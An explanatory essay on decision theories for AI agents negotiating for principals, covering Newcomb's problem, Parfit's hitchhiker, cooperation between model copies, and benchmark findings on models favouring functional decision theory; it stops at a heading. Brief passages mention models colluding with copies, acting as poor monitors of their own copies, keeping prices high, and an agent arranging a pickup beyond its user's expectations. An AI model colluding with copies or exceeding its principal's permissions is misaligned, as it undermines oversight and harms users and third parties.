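# Decision theory in AI agents that act for a principal

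## Acting for someone else, and three ways to reason about a choice

Decision theory is the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. The philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it usually consider a person choosing for herself. Brokers and lawyers choose for someone else, and increasingly so do AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write messages, negotiate, book and pay, sometimes with nobody watching each step. On most errands, the rival theories of rational choice recommend the same action. Their recommendations differ when other people act on a forecast of what the agent will do. This happens often in bargaining, and promises and threats are made mainly to influence such forecasts.

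### A bicycle bought by proxy

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI models did all the trading. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into the standing instructions for that person's agent. After that, nobody could intervene, and the agents closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals, worth a little over $4,000 in total.

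One employee, Rowan, had an agent looking for a bike. An agent for Rowan's colleague Celine offered a folding bike for around $75. The bike was about ten years old and needed some repair. Rowan's agent countered with $55, Celine's agent suggested $65, and they agreed on that price.

Rowan is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. The copy of Claude that haggled for Rowan is the *agent*. The *counterparty* is whoever the agent deals with, here Celine's agent and, behind it, Celine. From Celine's side, the labels swap. *Intent* is what the principal wants from the delegation, including whatever the instructions leave unsaid, which can be a lot. For example, one participant's agent in the same market bought a snowboard identical to the one its principal already owned, and a ten-minute interview is unlikely to prevent purchases like that.

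Commercial products keep the principal closer to the decision, at least for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for the company's agents that includes a security check on every purchase. Users review the items and total before approving the payment, but Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time.

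Rowan's agent had to buy a bike for as little as possible, and for less than $100. To do that, it also had to predict what would happen if it offered $55, offered $70, or walked away. These predictions depend mostly on ordinary knowledge about bikes and sellers, which some agents have more of or use better. In a parallel run of the experiment, a smaller Claude model acting for Celine sold the same bike to the same buyer for only $38. That difference is due to bargaining skill, and a better model removes it.

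A second ingredient, separate from skill, is how a chooser imagines the world in which they act differently. Anyone who asks "what would happen if I did this?" has to decide which other things change along with the act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that two choosers with the same preferences can choose different acts because they build these imagined worlds differently. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, likewise traces the disagreement between decision theories to what a chooser may hold fixed while comparing options. Rowan's instructions covered outcomes but seem to include nothing about what to hold fixed, which few people have ever been asked.

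### Two formulas

The theories all recommend the act with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The utility U(o) of an outcome *o* is a number for how much the chooser, or the principal, wants it. The theories disagree about which probability to use in the sum.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

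EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome once we learn that the chooser does *a*. It reflects what the act indicates as well as what it causes. A chooser who weighs outcomes by this probability picks the act that would be the best news.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out a calculus for the effects of interventions. To find P(o | do(a)), you draw a diagram of what causes what, set the act to *a*, and cut the links from whatever would normally have led to the act. You then work out how the act's effects change and leave everything else as it was. For example, a falling barometer needle is good evidence of a storm, so P(storm | needle low) is high. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm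 | do(needle low)) is the same as the chance of a storm before the push.

CDT is the academic standard. Soares and Fallenstein note that the same reasoning underlies much of economics and game theory, as well as the decision software in many older AI systems. The choice of formula hardly matters for everyday decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows that the two formulas give the same number whenever every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects. For example, if an offer of $55 is linked to the seller's reply only because the seller hears the offer and responds, P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal. They differ when something else in the world is correlated with the act without being caused by it, and the simplest way to create such a correlation is to have someone predict the act beforehand.

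### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A participant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the participant, forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing can now change the contents. The participant knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

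Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the sums. Under EDT, a one-boxer has probability R of finding the million:

EU(one box) = R × 1,000,000

A two-boxer gets the million as well as the thousand only if the predictor slipped up:

EU(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

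The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the first is $900,000 and the second is $101,000. At 99%, they are $990,000 and $11,000. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would rise to 55%.

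Under CDT the accuracy drops out. The contents of the opaque box are not an effect of the choice, so the chance that it is full, call it p, is the same in both sums:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, and R appears nowhere.

Now suppose a principal sends an agent into the room with the instruction "bring back as much money as you can". This describes the wanted outcome about as completely as an instruction can. The agent may treat utility as dollars, so nothing is unclear about taste, risk or manners, but it still does not know how many boxes to take.

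The best short argument for taking both boxes is dominance. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. A friend who could see into the box would advise taking both in either case. The best short argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so tend to end up richer. With a 99% accurate predictor, nearly all one-boxers get a million dollars and nearly all two-boxers get a thousand. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one could ask anyone who two-boxes on grounds of rationality.

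Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, so losing out on the prize doesn't show that a person chose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone can always design a contest that rewards irrationality. A rich eccentric could reward exactly the people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. But they say Newcomb's predictor ignores how people reason and responds only to the act she expects, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million. They also object that the dominance argument assumes its conclusion. Comparing the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed is already reasoning as CDT does, so the comparison can't independently support CDT.

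That objection seems right, but comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is close to doing the EDT calculation. EDT also has an awkward case, the smoking lesion, where it advises giving up a harmless pleasure only because the pleasure is a symptom of disease. The debate has gone on for more than fifty years and remains unsettled.

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks predictors of this kind could exist outside philosophy papers. A predictor could sort participants into categories using information such as education and medical history, then forecast that each will do what people in the same category usually did. It could be far from perfect, because the theories already disagree at accuracies just above 50.05%. Neal argues for taking both boxes in such realistic cases. But he thinks a predictor could only achieve near-perfect accuracy by simulating the participant's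 thoughts in detail, and the participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore be what causes the predictor to fill the box, in which case CDT also favours taking one box. The result that CDT takes both boxes at any accuracy therefore relies on the usual assumption that the chooser knows she is standing in front of the boxes after the prediction has been made.

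EDT's recommendation also depends on the choice still being evidence about what is in the opaque box. Neal discusses a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and her fellow students overwhelmingly favour two boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Taking one box would no longer indicate a million dollars, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Information that arrives before the choice can therefore remove EDT's reason for one-boxing, which leaves room for a third way to reason.

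### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless reasoning

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers a ride to the city, on condition that the traveller withdraws $1,000 on arrival and hands it over. The driver cannot enforce this, but she can spot lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, should the traveller pay?

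A traveller who follows CDT refuses to pay. The rescue has already happened, so paying cannot cause it and would only make the traveller $1,000 poorer. A traveller who follows EDT in its usual form also refuses. This form *updates*, which means the chooser first takes into account everything they have observed and then picks the act that would be the best news. Given that the traveller is already safe, paying indicates nothing good and only means having $1,000 less. A clear-headed traveller of either kind can foresee this refusal while still in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver notices this and drives on without them.

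*Updateless reasoning* puts the question earlier. It compares whole *policies*, where a policy is a rule that gives an act for each situation the chooser might meet, and it judges them from a standpoint before the facts in question were known. The relevant policies here are "pay if I reach the city" and "refuse if I reach the city". If the driver reads honest and dishonest travellers equally well, a traveller with the first policy loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000,000 in the remaining one, an expected loss of $10,990. A traveller with the second policy gets a free ride one time in a hundred and otherwise stays in the desert, an expected loss of $990,000. The first policy is better by a wide margin, so the updateless traveller adopts it and, on reaching the city, pays. Formally, with π for a policy and *x* for what the chooser observes:

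π* = the policy with the highest Σ P(o | π) × U(o); on observing x, do π*(x)

The observation *x* does not appear inside the probability because the agent uses it only to look up which act the chosen policy prescribes. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes this procedure. The agent first scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, once and in advance, then applies the highest-scoring one to whatever input arrives. The formula as written is the evidential version, and replacing π with do(π) gives the causal version.

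Updateless choosers remember what they have seen, but they do not use it to reconsider which policy to follow. The traveller in the city knows that the danger is over and still keeps to the same policy.

It is disputed whether this is rational or just a useful habit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves gladly sign a binding agreement in the desert, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to do the act without being bound. Some causal decision theorists reject that inference. They think it can be rational to want to be bound on Monday and, if no one did the binding, still rational to walk away on Tuesday.

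Much of the sharper disagreement concerns a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the participant to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that a participant who sees the million should clearly take both boxes, since this guarantees $1,000 more, and that the greater wealth of one-boxers does not change this. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the case has exactly the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, because both give a benefit worth a million dollars to those who would predictably give up a thousand after receiving it. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes therefore needs to explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the explanation is moral, since refusing to pay the driver means cheating someone who saved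 your life, while people don't feel that taking both boxes cheats the predictor.

That suspicion matters for an agent acting for someone else. People may want their agent to pay the driver because they would be ashamed not to, or because being the kind of person who pays is what gets them rescued. Both reasons support paying in the hitchhiker's case, so an agent that watched its principal pay would still not know which reason to apply in the next case.

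### Functional decision theory and its updateless relatives

The updateless idea answers the question *when* to evaluate a choice. It leaves open which sort of dependence to count, and on that point there is a third option besides evidence and causation. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call theirs *functional decision theory* (FDT). The proposal is to treat a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7336 is the output of adding 6288 and 1048. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. If one imagines addition itself giving a different answer, one has to imagine both displays changing. In the same way, a predictor with an accurate model of the chooser is in effect running the chooser's procedure ahead of time. So FDT asks what would follow if the procedure gave a certain output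 everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my procedure, given x, outputs a)) × U(o)

An FDT agent takes one box because, if its procedure output "two boxes," the predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty. It also pays the driver. The prediction and the act match because both depend on the same procedure, like the answers of two calculators doing the same sum, so this reasoning doesn't assume backward causation.

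The theory closest to FDT is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and inputs, and to work out what would happen in every program that runs that code if it returned one output instead of another. The algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has seen. Soares and Fallenstein later distinguished two ideas in the proposal. The first is to choose policies instead of single acts. The second, which FDT is built around, is to treat the choice as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever it occurs.

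FDT and UDT are therefore closely related and agree in most examples, but they are constructed differently. In its developed form, UDT picks a policy, meaning a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The published formula for FDT picks one output for the situation at hand, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranges over policies. FDT also relies on a diagram of logical dependence, on which the agent intervenes as in CDT. Dai's proposal has no such diagram and instead uses an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what each output would imply. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe that UDT was meant to be evidential in spirit, but that neither theory is defined formally enough for a strict comparison.

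MacDermott and colleagues classify these theories more neatly, by treating the kind of dependence (evidential, causal or functional) and whether the agent updates as two separate choices. In this scheme, CDT and EDT each have an updateless version, and FDT combines updatelessness with functional dependence.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, once in the city |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | refuse |
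| EDT | one box | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | one box | pay |
| Updateless EDT | one box | pay |
| FDT | one box | pay |

Updateless CDT, in the third row, takes only one box, although a causal reasoner is expected to take both. Its policy was already in place when the predictor examined it, so the prediction is one of the policy's effects. For an agent that has to deal with predictors and promises, whether to update therefore often matters more than whether to reason from causes or evidence. The choice of dependence matters again when the correlation does not come from anyone examining the agent. For example, when two agents built on the same model face each other, updateless CDT still treats the other's behaviour as given, while FDT does not.

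FDT requires knowing which things in the world depend logically on a given procedure. Statisticians have methods for working out from data what causes what, but nobody has a comparable method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. A perfect copy clearly depends on one's procedure and a stone clearly does not, but most counterparties fall somewhere in between. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers already regard as dubious.

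They also say this is more relevant to AI than to people because humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour, while an AI system's code and weights can be duplicated or inspected by others.

In an early attempt to hand the question back to the principal, a commenter on Dai's post proposed that an AI should do "what my creator would want me to do". The AI would imagine that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table of the best response to every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it received. This rule handles counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying up after losing a coin toss, because the creator stood to gain from an AI that pays when writing the code. Another commenter called it "pass the buck" decision theory. The name fits because the creator would need some way of deciding which response is best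 before filling in the table. An agent that got its table from a causal decision theorist could behave quite differently from one that got it from an evidential decision theorist, even if both creators wanted the same things.

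## Where an ordinary negotiation forces the choice

Newcomb's boxes and the driver in the desert are artificial, but similar choices arise in business. Suppose a company that makes water pumps wants a new motor from a supplier. Both companies have AI agents negotiate for them, and both agents run on the same model. The pump maker has told its agent to get as much profit from the deal as it can. Early on, each agent must decide whether to show the other its company's cost data. Later, the pump maker's agent must decide whether to pay a bonus for a rushed delivery. All sums below are in thousands of dollars.

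### Showing the cost data

If both agents disclose, the engineers can find the cheapest design and each company earns 30. If both withhold, they settle for a standard motor and earn 10 each. If only one discloses, the other uses the figures to bargain harder and earns 40, while the company that disclosed earns nothing. The agents decide at the same time, and the companies don't expect to deal again. The table lists the pump maker's profit first.

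| | Supplier's agent discloses | Supplier's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker's agent discloses | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Pump maker's agent withholds | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by withholding, whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both withhold than if both disclose. In this version, disclosing always costs an agent's own company 10 and brings the other company 30.

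Let q be the chance that the supplier's agent discloses. Under CDT, q is the same in both sums, because neither agent's choice affects the other's:

EU(disclose) = 30q

EU(withhold) = 40q + 10(1 − q) = 30q + 10

Withholding is ahead by 10 whatever q is. Under EDT, the agent's own choice is evidence about what a second copy of the same model will choose. Let s be the probability that the two choose alike, whichever option the pump maker's agent takes:

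EU(disclose) = 30s

EU(withhold) = 10s + 40(1 − s) = 40 − 30s

Disclosing has the higher expected value when s exceeds 2/3 (from 60s > 40). At s = 90%, the expected values are 27 for disclosing and 13 for withholding. At 60%, they are 18 and 22, so EDT recommends withholding too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter named "superrationality" in 1983, and notes that AI agents may often meet others based on the same chatbot. A causal decision theorist will object that disclosing doesn't cause the supplier's agent to disclose, so the pump maker gives up 10 and gains only evidence that the supplier's agent will disclose too. An evidential decision theorist will reply that a copy persuaded by this objection will usually face another copy persuaded by it, and both companies will then earn 10. FDT also recommends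 disclosing if the two agents run the same procedure, while updateless CDT recommends withholding.

Running both agents on the same model does not guarantee a high s. Suppose the model discloses in 90% of such deals, for reasons that vary at random from one run to the next. Two copies will then make the same choice 82% of the time, but one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's, so EDT recommends withholding. EDT recommends disclosing only if the probability that the other agent discloses is higher, by more than 1/3, given that this agent discloses than given that it withholds. Different instructions can also remove the correlation. If the supplier has ordered its agent never to reveal costs, the decision the pump maker's agent makes is no evidence about what the supplier's agent will do.

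### Paying the bonus

The companies agree on a motor, and then the pump maker finds that it needs the motors early. A rushed delivery would be worth 50 to it. Its agent offers the supplier a bonus of 5 for rushing, but the offer isn't enforceable. The supplier will rush only if it predicts that the pump maker will pay, and its predictions are right 90% of the time, both for agents that pay and for agents that don't.

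Policy of paying: 0.9 × (50 − 5) = 40.5

Policy of not paying: 0.1 × 50 = 5

An agent whose policy is to pay misses out on the rushed delivery one time in ten, when the supplier wrongly predicts that it won't pay, and it then owes nothing. Paying is the better policy if the supplier predicts correctly more than about 53% of the time. A supplier's agent that runs on the same model as the buyer's might reach that accuracy by working out what it would do in the buyer's place.

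The motors have arrived early and the 5 is still in the pump maker's account. The agent is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, while updateless reasoning recommends paying. The next table shows the pump maker's total earnings from the deal under each theory, assuming the supplier's agent is an exact copy for the cost data and predicts with 90% accuracy whether the bonus will be paid.

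| Theory | Cost data | Bonus | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | withhold | keep | 15 |
| EDT | disclose | keep | 35 |
| Updateless CDT | withhold | pay | 50.5 |
| Updateless EDT, FDT | disclose | pay | 70.5 |

Causal decision theorists would not accept the last column as a ranking of the theories, just as they don't accept that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer. But the pump maker asked only for profit, and for every possible combination of the two choices, there is a theory that recommends it as the way to pursue profit.

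### The argument that no default is neutral

A developer cannot avoid this choice by building an agent with no view on decision theory. The agent has to do something about the cost data and the bonus, and the theories disagree about what it should do. The pump maker has told the agent what the company values, but not how to work out which act serves those values. So the agent's behaviour will settle a question that the pump maker left open, even if nobody involved is aware of it.

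An agent can't avoid the choice by doing nothing. If it stays silent about costs, it has withheld them, and if it drops the matter of the bonus, it has kept the money. "Do nothing unless told to" therefore matches CDT in both halves of the deal. Tossing a coin isn't neutral either. If two copies toss separate coins to decide whether to disclose the cost data, each company earns 20 on average, which is more than if both withhold and less than if both disclose.

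The argument seems valid, but its premises hold less widely than the example suggests.

### How often the theories really disagree

Most business happens between parties who expect to deal with each other again, and this makes the theories' recommendations tend to agree. Suppose that after each order there is a chance d of another, and that the supplier rushes every order until a bonus goes unpaid, then never rushes again. Keeping the 5 now would risk future profits with an expected value of 45d/(1 − d), so CDT recommends paying if d exceeds 10%. Similarly, if each agent discloses until the other withholds and never discloses afterwards, CDT recommends disclosing if d exceeds a third. Reputation has a similar effect when other suppliers hear about the unpaid bonus. So does a contract that makes the bonus enforceable, or that imposes a penalty of more than 10 for withholding cost data.

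These remedies have gaps. Repeated dealing makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because if both agents withhold every time, neither has a reason to change. Courts can enforce only what someone can prove, and it is hard to prove that a company withheld a cost figure. Hammond and colleagues note that the law on AI agents' contractual obligations is underdeveloped.

Agents may also make one-off dealings more common, because approaching a stranger takes them almost no effort. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Restaurants have relied on the fact that few people would spend an evening on the phone doing this.

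The theories also diverge when the two sides are similar, and consumer products are now making such similarity more common. Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that can negotiate for its user, and suggested using it to sell a car for more money. Muse runs on a single model, Muse Spark. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly 3% of the population, set up accounts in a month and a half. If buyers and sellers met at random, both would have a Muse account in about one deal in a thousand, and in many of those at least one of them would haggle in person. But the share grows with the square of adoption, so if half of all traders used Muse, both sides would have it in one deal in four.

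Businesses are getting agents as well. *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (Reuters, 2026) describes a Meta product that can close sales for a company, and more than a million businesses were already using earlier chatbot versions. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta is also designing an open protocol through which personal agents can deal with companies' agents. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent could then come from the same developer and perhaps run on the same model.

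OpenAI's Dots can also email and buy things for their users. When they launched in September 2026, they ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month subscribers to those paying $20, and brought them to Europe. But by then it had begun to route different tasks to different models, so two Dots in a negotiation may be less alike than their shared name suggests. An agent that reasons evidentially would have to estimate how alike they are.

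Similarity can also matter when the agents never talk to each other. Hutchinson describes an agent that refreshes a shop's page 500 times a minute to be first in line for a new product, and notes that thousands of such agents arriving at once could crash the site. Under CDT, one user's agent has good reason to refresh that fast, since its own requests hardly affect whether the site stays up. Under EDT, deciding to refresh that fast suggests that thousands of copies are deciding the same, in which case nobody gets the product. Many website owners now block agents, partly because they fear such behaviour.

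### Asking the principal

An agent could put a hard choice to its principal, and the products already do some of this. In its launch announcement, Meta promises that Muse will check with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. In practice, people give some permissions in advance. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, reports seller Matt Robb's complaint that Muse had agreed a price with a buyer, given out his home address and arranged a pickup without his approval. But EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explains that Robb had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages. He expected it to ask again before anyone visited. He was out when the buyer came, and the buyer left empty-handed after about 20 minutes. Robb had in effect approved a policy without working out which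 acts it covered.

If the pump maker's agent asks its manager about the bonus when the invoice is due, the supplier has already made its prediction and the motors are in the warehouse, so the manager has the same reason to refuse as the agent had. A supplier who knows that the agent always refers bonuses to the manager will try to predict the manager instead. "Ask before paying" is therefore itself a policy, worth 40.5 if the manager is someone who pays and 5 if not, provided the supplier predicts managers as well as it predicts agents. In the cost-data case, referring the question to the two companies means that two people decide instead of two copies of a model. Their choices are probably less closely linked, which may remove EDT's reason for disclosing.

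Asking the manager before the supplier makes its prediction works much better. A manager who wants profit and understands the situation would then probably tell the agent to pay. This leaves the decision with the principal, but the agent has to notice the problem early, and its choice of when to ask can influence the answer.

### What an instruction already contains

The premise that instructions fix only what the principal values is too strong, because many instructions specify acts. If the principal says "Pay every bonus you offer", the agent needs no decision theory for the second half of the deal. She can add as many such rules as she can think of, and the argument then applies only to the cases they miss.

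The principal's values can also make the theories agree, if the agent knows those values well enough. If the pump maker would give up more than 5 to keep its word, paying is best under every theory. If it values each dollar of the supplier's profit at more than a third of a dollar of its own, disclosing is best under every theory, because disclosure costs the pump maker 10 and brings the supplier 30. A fuller account of what the principal cares about would therefore resolve some apparent disagreements about decision theory. They remain if the principal wants only profit, as a company may well do.

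*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such an assistant as one that acts for a user "in line with the user's expectations". Those expectations could guide the agent where its instructions don't cover a case. Many managers would expect an agent, like an employee, to pay a bonus it had offered. They are likely to have less definite expectations about the cost data, because their ideas about representatives come from brokers and lawyers, who never negotiate with exact copies of themselves.

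Another objection is that the pump maker does not need to choose a decision theory, just as it does not need to choose the rules of arithmetic. If one theory is correct, an agent that follows it is just competent. This would justify a particular default but would not make it neutral, and someone would still have to pick a theory while experts disagree about which one is correct.

In practice that someone is likely to be the developer, whose training shapes how every copy behaves. The pump maker can instruct only its own agent, but a developer that supplies both agents can cause both to disclose. So even by CDT's standards, the developer would do better for its two customers by training the model to disclose to copies of itself, which earns them 30 each instead of 10. But a model that disclosed to everyone would earn nothing against a rival's agent that withheld.

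Cooperation between copies can also harm other people. If two copies set prices for competing shops, the reasoning that leads to 30 each in the motor deal would lead them to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and that margins then rose by 28% where two stations shared a local market. Those programs adapted to data such as rivals' prices and didn't need to reason about copies, but drivers still paid more. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise profit has not said whether it should do so by not undercutting a copy of itself next door.

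## Which decision theory today's AI models favour

The models that agents run on favour some decision theories over others. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading models of mid-2026, each named FDT as the correct decision theory 100 times out of 100. A pump maker that used either model to negotiate would also get this opinion, probably without knowing it. It is less clear how much such opinions affect what a model does.

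### A benchmark for decision theory

Much of the evidence comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. In these problems, someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction of the chooser or on reasoning similar to the chooser's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a team at Redwood Research built the benchmark, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

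The 407 capability questions have correct answers, each checked by a second expert. A typical question describes a scenario and asks what CDT would recommend. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, compared with 40% for random guessing. If a model this strong prefers one theory, it is unlikely to be because it misunderstands what the others recommend.

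The other 130 questions measure attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. They have no correct answers, so the scoring records whether each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. A question need not mention either theory. For example, if a question asks whether to vote in an election, voting might count as the EDT answer, because deciding to vote is evidence that like-minded people will vote too.

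The benchmark has no separate label for FDT. FDT and EDT recommend the same answer on most questions, so a model that follows FDT will appear to favour EDT. Some questions also measure more than decision theory, such as one about whether an assistant must warn its user that a program will produce an agent that follows CDT.

### Stronger models agree less with CDT

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published the dataset and found that models with higher capability scores tended to give more EDT answers. The benchmark's developers have since looked at newer models. The correlation between capability and disagreement with CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, about 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all developers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Squaring these figures shows that capability statistically accounts for 94% of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's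 models and 30% among OpenAI's.

Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitude as well as capability does, with the same correlation of 0.97. The correlation with capability therefore doesn't show that capability causes the attitude. Anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, including the training text, could produce the same correlation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, confirms the general pattern. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. When Anthropic had them reason more before answering, they answered more capability questions correctly and agreed with EDT more often.

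Anthropic then read Mythos 5's reasoning on the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Twelve cases is a small sample, but they suggest that the apparent growth in support for EDT is really support for FDT.

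One of the cases was the XOR blackmail puzzle. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal worth $150 million in damage is coming, or the recipient will pay on getting the letter. EDT recommends paying because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't prevent a scandal. FDT also recommends refusing, because a recipient who always refuses gets the letter only when a scandal was coming anyway. Mythos 5 refused. It also recognised the puzzle, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and noted that "No" was the expected answer, so Anthropic warns that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result.

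Anthropic measures these attitudes because models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. That could make them easier for other agents to cooperate with, but also poor monitors of their own copies. Anthropic seems to have dropped the subject from newer cards. No decision theory evaluation appears in the tables of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, or its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

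### How training against copies teaches defection

The Kimi experiment, from August 2026, shows that training can push a model towards CDT. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers a copy's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2.

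The experimenters wrote 32 prompts with this structure. In one, two vendors at a one-day fair choose at the same time whether to hold their price or slash it, and each knows that the other is the same model reading the same sheet. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

The training method was reinforcement learning. In each round, Kimi answered a prompt 16 times, and each response's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. The algorithm then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

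Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperating response meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, while a defecting response meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors:

Score for cooperating: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47

Score for defecting: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The group's average score is 0.75. Cooperating responses score 0.28 below it and defecting responses 0.85 above it, so the training makes defection more likely in the next round. The same happens with any other mix of the two, because a defecting response always scores 17/15 points (about 1.13) more than a cooperating one in the same group.

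Meanwhile, the model's average score across the group falls from 0.75 towards zero as defection spreads, because with these payoffs the average equals the share of responses that cooperate. If all 16 responses cooperated, each would score 1, but none would be above average, so the algorithm would reinforce none of them.

Like CDT, the algorithm compares how much each choice earns against opponents whose choices are already fixed. This comparison leaves out the benefit that a more cooperative model would meet more cooperative copies. Training on the raw scores, without subtracting the group average, would push in the same direction on average, but with more noise. In 2021 Bell and colleagues proved a related result, that one family of learning algorithms can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT in settings like this. Rewarding each copy with the pair's total points would instead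 favour cooperation, because every switch from defecting to cooperating adds one point to the total.

### What happened to Kimi's opinions

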